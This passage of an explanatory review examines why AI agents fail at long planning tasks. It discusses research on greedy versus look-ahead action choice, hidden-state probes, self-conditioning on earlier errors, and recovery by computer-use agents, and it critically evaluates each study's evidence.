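where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t=h$ the probability is 50%.

METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. Human working time also doesn't convert into a number of agent steps.

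Most experiments on why planning fails have used models much weaker than the best current agents, so they show how planning can go wrong but not how far those agents get. Measuring an agent's horizon doesn't explain why it failed. Failure has at least four possible causes, and one run can involve several.

| Cause | What the apple agent might do | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | Carry the cold apple to the side table because it is close, then have to come back to heat it | Supply the right first action |
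| A correct judgement that doesn't reach the output | Try to use the microwave although its activations indicate that it is full | Compare the activations with the answer, then change them |
| Faulty execution | Follow a good plan but lose track of which step comes next | Supply the whole plan |
| Failure to recover | Put the apple down in the wrong room and carry on as if still holding it | Start the agent from a known error |

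### Choosing a first step without looking ahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied look-ahead with questions about a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links connect people, places and things. The agent must follow links from something named in the question to the answer. For each question, the researchers supplied part of the graph, including at least one path to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

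In an invented example, a question asks for the official language of the country where a novelist was born. The novelist moved abroad and writes in a foreign language.

| First link | Its score | Best second link | Its score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "writes in", to a language | 0.8 | "spoken in", to a country | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "born in", to a country | 0.5 | "official language", to a language | 0.9 | 1.4 |

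A greedy agent takes the link with the best immediate score. It follows "writes in", which sounds relevant because the question asks about a language, and reaches the wrong language. An agent that looks ahead adds up the scores over two steps and chooses "born in".

Beam search keeps several partial paths and ranks them by their scores so far. A beam of two would keep both links in the example and could still find the answer. But if eight other links had scored above 0.5, a beam of eight, the size Wang and colleagues used, would have dropped "born in" before its second score was counted.

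The paper also introduces a fourth method, FLARE, which simulates 16 possible continuations of up to three steps from the current point. A language model scores each simulated path as a whole, and FLARE credits that score to every link on the path. It then follows whichever first link has the highest average score and repeats the process from the new position, so it never commits to more than one step at a time.

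The table gives averages over three sets of questions. The accuracy column also averages over four models and two agent programs.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
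| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

A trap is a first link that has one of the best immediate scores but leads to a much worse outcome than another available link does. Greedy choice picks the link with the best immediate score, so its high rate of choosing traps partly follows from this definition.

The trap rates also don't seem to cover the same questions as the accuracy figures. On WebQSP, one of the three sets, greedy choice took a trap 51.8% of the time and reached the answer after only 6.1% of its errors. Those rates would limit its accuracy to about 51%, but with Llama 3.1 8B it answered at least 73.8% of the questions correctly. The trap rates may cover only some of the questions. Beam search took more traps than greedy choice but was still more accurate, so the trap rate is a poor guide to overall performance.

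To test whether the first choice causes the later failure, the researchers controlled which link each method chose first. All the methods they compared performed about equally well after a forced correct link, and all of them failed after a forced trap. The similar performance after a correct link is good evidence that the methods differ mainly in how they choose the first link. The failures after a trap are less informative, because some traps make the answer impossible to reach.

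The questions also required few links, usually one or two in WebQSP and two to four in the harder set, CWQ. Fixing the first link of a two-link path solves half the problem, which isn't true of the first step in a 50-step coding run.

FLARE's advantage over simple look-ahead has at least two possible sources. It searches more, and it judges whole paths instead of adding up scores for single steps. Testing the simple method with the same path scores would separate these two effects.

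In ALFWorld, a *ReAct* agent using GPT-4o mini completed 61.3% of tasks by itself, 66.7% with beam search and 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without explicit tree search. If the agents are otherwise comparable, training can provide most of the benefit of search.

FLARE also changed how runs failed. Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs for each method and question set. Most failures with greedy choice and beam search began with a bad early link, while more of the failures with FLARE came from going in circles or stopping too soon.

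### What the theorem about greedy choice assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Let $\hat u(s,a)$ be the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, and suppose $\hat u(s,a) > \hat u(s,b)$. For any number $M>0$, they construct an environment in which $a$ leads to a total reward of 0 and $b$ leads to $M$. The greedy agent chooses $a$ and gets 0 instead of $M$.

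The proof fixes the scores first and then places the reward where they point away from it. It doesn't assume that the scores contain any information about future rewards. It also doesn't show that they lack such information in a trained model. A score could already include everything that follows:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the situation that $a$ leads to. If the scores in the novelist example are rewards, $Q^*$ is 0.9 for "writes in" and 1.4 for "born in". An agent that greedily chooses the higher $Q^*$ takes the right link without simulating anything.

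The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a real example. Always playing its most probable move would count as greedy, yet its probabilities depend on later moves. What went into the score matters, and the theorem doesn't specify it.

Look-ahead of a fixed depth has the same weakness in the worst case. If an agent sees $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, and no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, the researchers can build an environment in which it loses at least

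$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

For a 13-step task with a two-step look-ahead, that is four rewards of the maximum size, each just beyond what the agent can see.

Wang and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning by language models as a greedy policy, which is a modelling assumption. In the experiments, a program chose the link with the highest score, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can discuss later steps before choosing. Xu and colleagues found short horizons in written reasoning, which is compatible with greedy choice but doesn't establish it. To test the assumption, researchers would need to change only the later consequences of two first steps and check whether the model's own preference between them changes.

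### Correct judgements that don't reach the answer

A model might represent the consequences of an action correctly and still give the wrong answer. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases while studying whether planning is one ability or several. The study used open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and 1,040 problems from ACPBench-Hard, a test based on formal planning puzzles.

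Some of its tasks concern single actions, such as listing the actions that are possible now or identifying what an action changes. Others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as determining whether a fact can ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the kitchen, "Can the agent open the microwave now?" is an example of the first kind, and "Must the agent hold the apple at some point in every successful plan?" is an example of the second.

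The researchers compared statistical models of the answers. In the one they preferred, the probability that model $i$ solves problem $j$ is a product:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})$$

The two $\theta$ values are the model's abilities, the $b$ values are the problem's difficulties, and $\sigma$ turns each difference into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the product is only 0.18, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. This version predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. The gain is modest, but this version also scored better on standard measures that penalise extra parameters.

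The first ability, operational reasoning, improved strongly with model size and written reasoning, but the second, structural enumeration, hardly changed. This may be partly a floor effect, because models asked to name an action that could never become possible were right only 2.9% of the time, which makes gradual progress hard to see.

Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether each candidate was valid. The probe was right in 66% of cases, while the models' own judgments were right in 50%. The paper gives two of the four combinations of probe and model results below, and the other two follow by subtraction.

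| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32.0% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18.0% |

The 32.0% are called externalization failures, in which the model has the right judgement internally but doesn't express it. When the task was to work out what an action changes, such cases made up 45.0% of the total, and the probe was right 88% of the time.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. If the models' verdicts were coin flips, unrelated to whether the probe was right, the probe would be right and the model wrong in $0.66\times0.50=33\%$ of cases, close to the 32.0% observed. The averages could hide a closer relationship within particular tasks or models, but the 32.0% doesn't by itself identify a group of problems in which the model represents the right answer internally and something prevents it from using that answer.

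A trained probe also has an advantage over the model because researchers give it the correct labels. It can learn which differences between hidden states go with valid answers, even if the model never uses those differences. It can also correct a simple bias in the model's answers. If half the candidates are valid, a model that labels them all "valid" will be right half the time, even if it assigns a higher probability to "valid" for the ones that are. Comparing the probe's AUC with the AUC of that probability would remove the effect of this bias.

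Question format also seems to matter. On separate yes-or-no questions about six of the tasks, average accuracy ranged from about 63% to 85%. These questions may have been easier, but models that score well on them can clearly make some judgements about planning.

The probe's advantage shows that the hidden states contain information about validity that the models' verdicts didn't use well. It doesn't show whether the models had formed a judgement. A blocked judgement would be much more plausible if steering along the probe's direction corrected wrong verdicts on new kinds of puzzle and steering along random directions didn't.

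A different intervention added information to the prompt. When asked which facts can become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.4% without a list of reachable facts, 70.0% with a complete list, and 36.9% with a partial one. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the content of the lists caused the changes in score.

The model could use a complete list of possibilities but had trouble producing one. When it had to write a program to explore them, it scored 35.4% on the same task, mostly because the program described the puzzle incorrectly or searched it incorrectly. Across all eight tasks, the model correctly answered all 325 problems for which its program explored the possibilities correctly. The main difficulty in these tasks seems to be working out what could happen, which is closer to missing look-ahead than to a blocked answer.

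The complete list also rescued similar shares of the two kinds of error, 12.2% where the probe had been right and 14.3% where it had been wrong. If the needed knowledge was already present where the probe had been right, the list might be expected to help more where it had been wrong, as the researchers had predicted. Their test found no difference, though it may have included too few cases to detect a small one.

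### Errors in carrying out a good plan

Even a perfect plan can fail if the agent makes mistakes while following it. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent can't correct mistakes, it completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. The length it can complete half the time is then

$$H_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing every step falls to 50% after about 69 steps when $p=0.99$ and about 693 when $p=0.999$. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can therefore make the manageable task ten times longer.

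Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately from planning by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

Larger models managed many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made almost no mistakes on a single turn. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, so an old error didn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

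Models may fail at long tasks because they work less reliably with a long context, or because their own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at the same later turn. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it.

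This effect may not show up in a score that only records whether the whole task succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first error and 95% after it. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with one if its accuracy stayed at 99%. But 37% of runs have no errors in both cases, because self-conditioning starts only after an error.

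Repeated addition is much simpler than an agent's work, so the test can isolate self-conditioning more easily. In a real environment, an error usually changes what the agent sees next, so later steps may be harder for reasons unrelated to self-conditioning. The ALFWorld deletion test showed that deleting the whole history isn't a good remedy. A program that removed only the mistaken answers and kept a correct record of the current state might avoid self-conditioning without the harm of deleting everything.

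### Returning to a good state after an error

An agent that makes errors can still finish its task if it recovers, either by going back to an earlier state or by finding a new route from the current one. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) tested the first method in agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard.

The researchers began with runs in which the agent had succeeded. They replayed each run's actions three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time, so the same actions would probably have the same effects again. They then picked a point in each run as the target and had a copy of the same model deliberately go off course from there, usually by one action in the short version and five in the long one. The agent under test started from the resulting error.

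The researchers checked whether the agent had returned to the target by replaying the rest of the original actions. They counted the return as a success if these actions completed the task and the screen closely matched the target. A screenshot alone would not be enough, because a file or setting can change without changing what is on the screen.

In one condition, the agent continued with its task. In another, the researchers told it to go back and showed it the target screen. The table gives results on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. The first two result columns show how often agents returned without being told to. The last two show how often they completed ordinary tasks with and without a separate recovery procedure.

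| Model | Returned, up to 2 steps | Returned, up to 10 steps | Tasks completed, no recovery | Tasks completed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Telling the agents to go back raised the rate at which they did so by an average of 17.86 percentage points across OSWorld and a similar set of Windows tasks. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents often can go back but don't do so unprompted. The improvement was small for EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which their developers had trained specifically to use computers. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward makes agents worse at recovering. This is plausible, but they didn't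 compare either model with a version from before that training.

The low rates without instructions are harder to interpret because an agent that notices a mistake may fix it another way and never return to the old screen, which the test counts as a failure. The test would also count the apple agent's switch to the stove as a failure. This way of scoring could also explain why three of the models did worse with more steps. An agent that keeps working on its task for ten steps will often be further from the old state, even if it is getting closer to the goal.

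METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. The earlier results are consistent with this, because an agent can adapt to an error by moving forward from it without being good at undoing it.

Returning to an earlier point in a task can still save effort. In another experiment, the researchers took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored the computer to an earlier point by replaying the recorded actions, and gave the agent up to five new attempts from there. The agent succeeded more often than when it restarted from the beginning, whether it resumed just before the error, at a random earlier step or at a step chosen by another model. The advantage was largest with only one or two attempts. The restorations were exact, so the results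 show how much recovery could help if it worked perfectly.

When the agents had to do the restoring themselves, the benefits were small and mixed (last two columns of the table). Each figure comes from two runs, and Qwen3.5-9B's results with recovery varied by about four percentage points, which is more than the gain. In a separate test with three runs per condition, all four versions of the procedure improved this model's results, by 0.8 to 4.9 points.

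The recovery procedure also included a separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, which checked each step for errors and chose where to return. The agent received extra steps for going back, beyond its usual limit. Either the separate model or the extra steps could account for some of the gain. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same warnings and the same extra steps but let it continue from where it was.

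Failed attempts at recovery can cause more errors. In one run, the agent was supposed to return to a screen with a font menu open, but a terminal window covered the restored screen and the menu was no longer visible. The agent followed its plan as if the menu were still there, scrolling down to look for Times New Roman.
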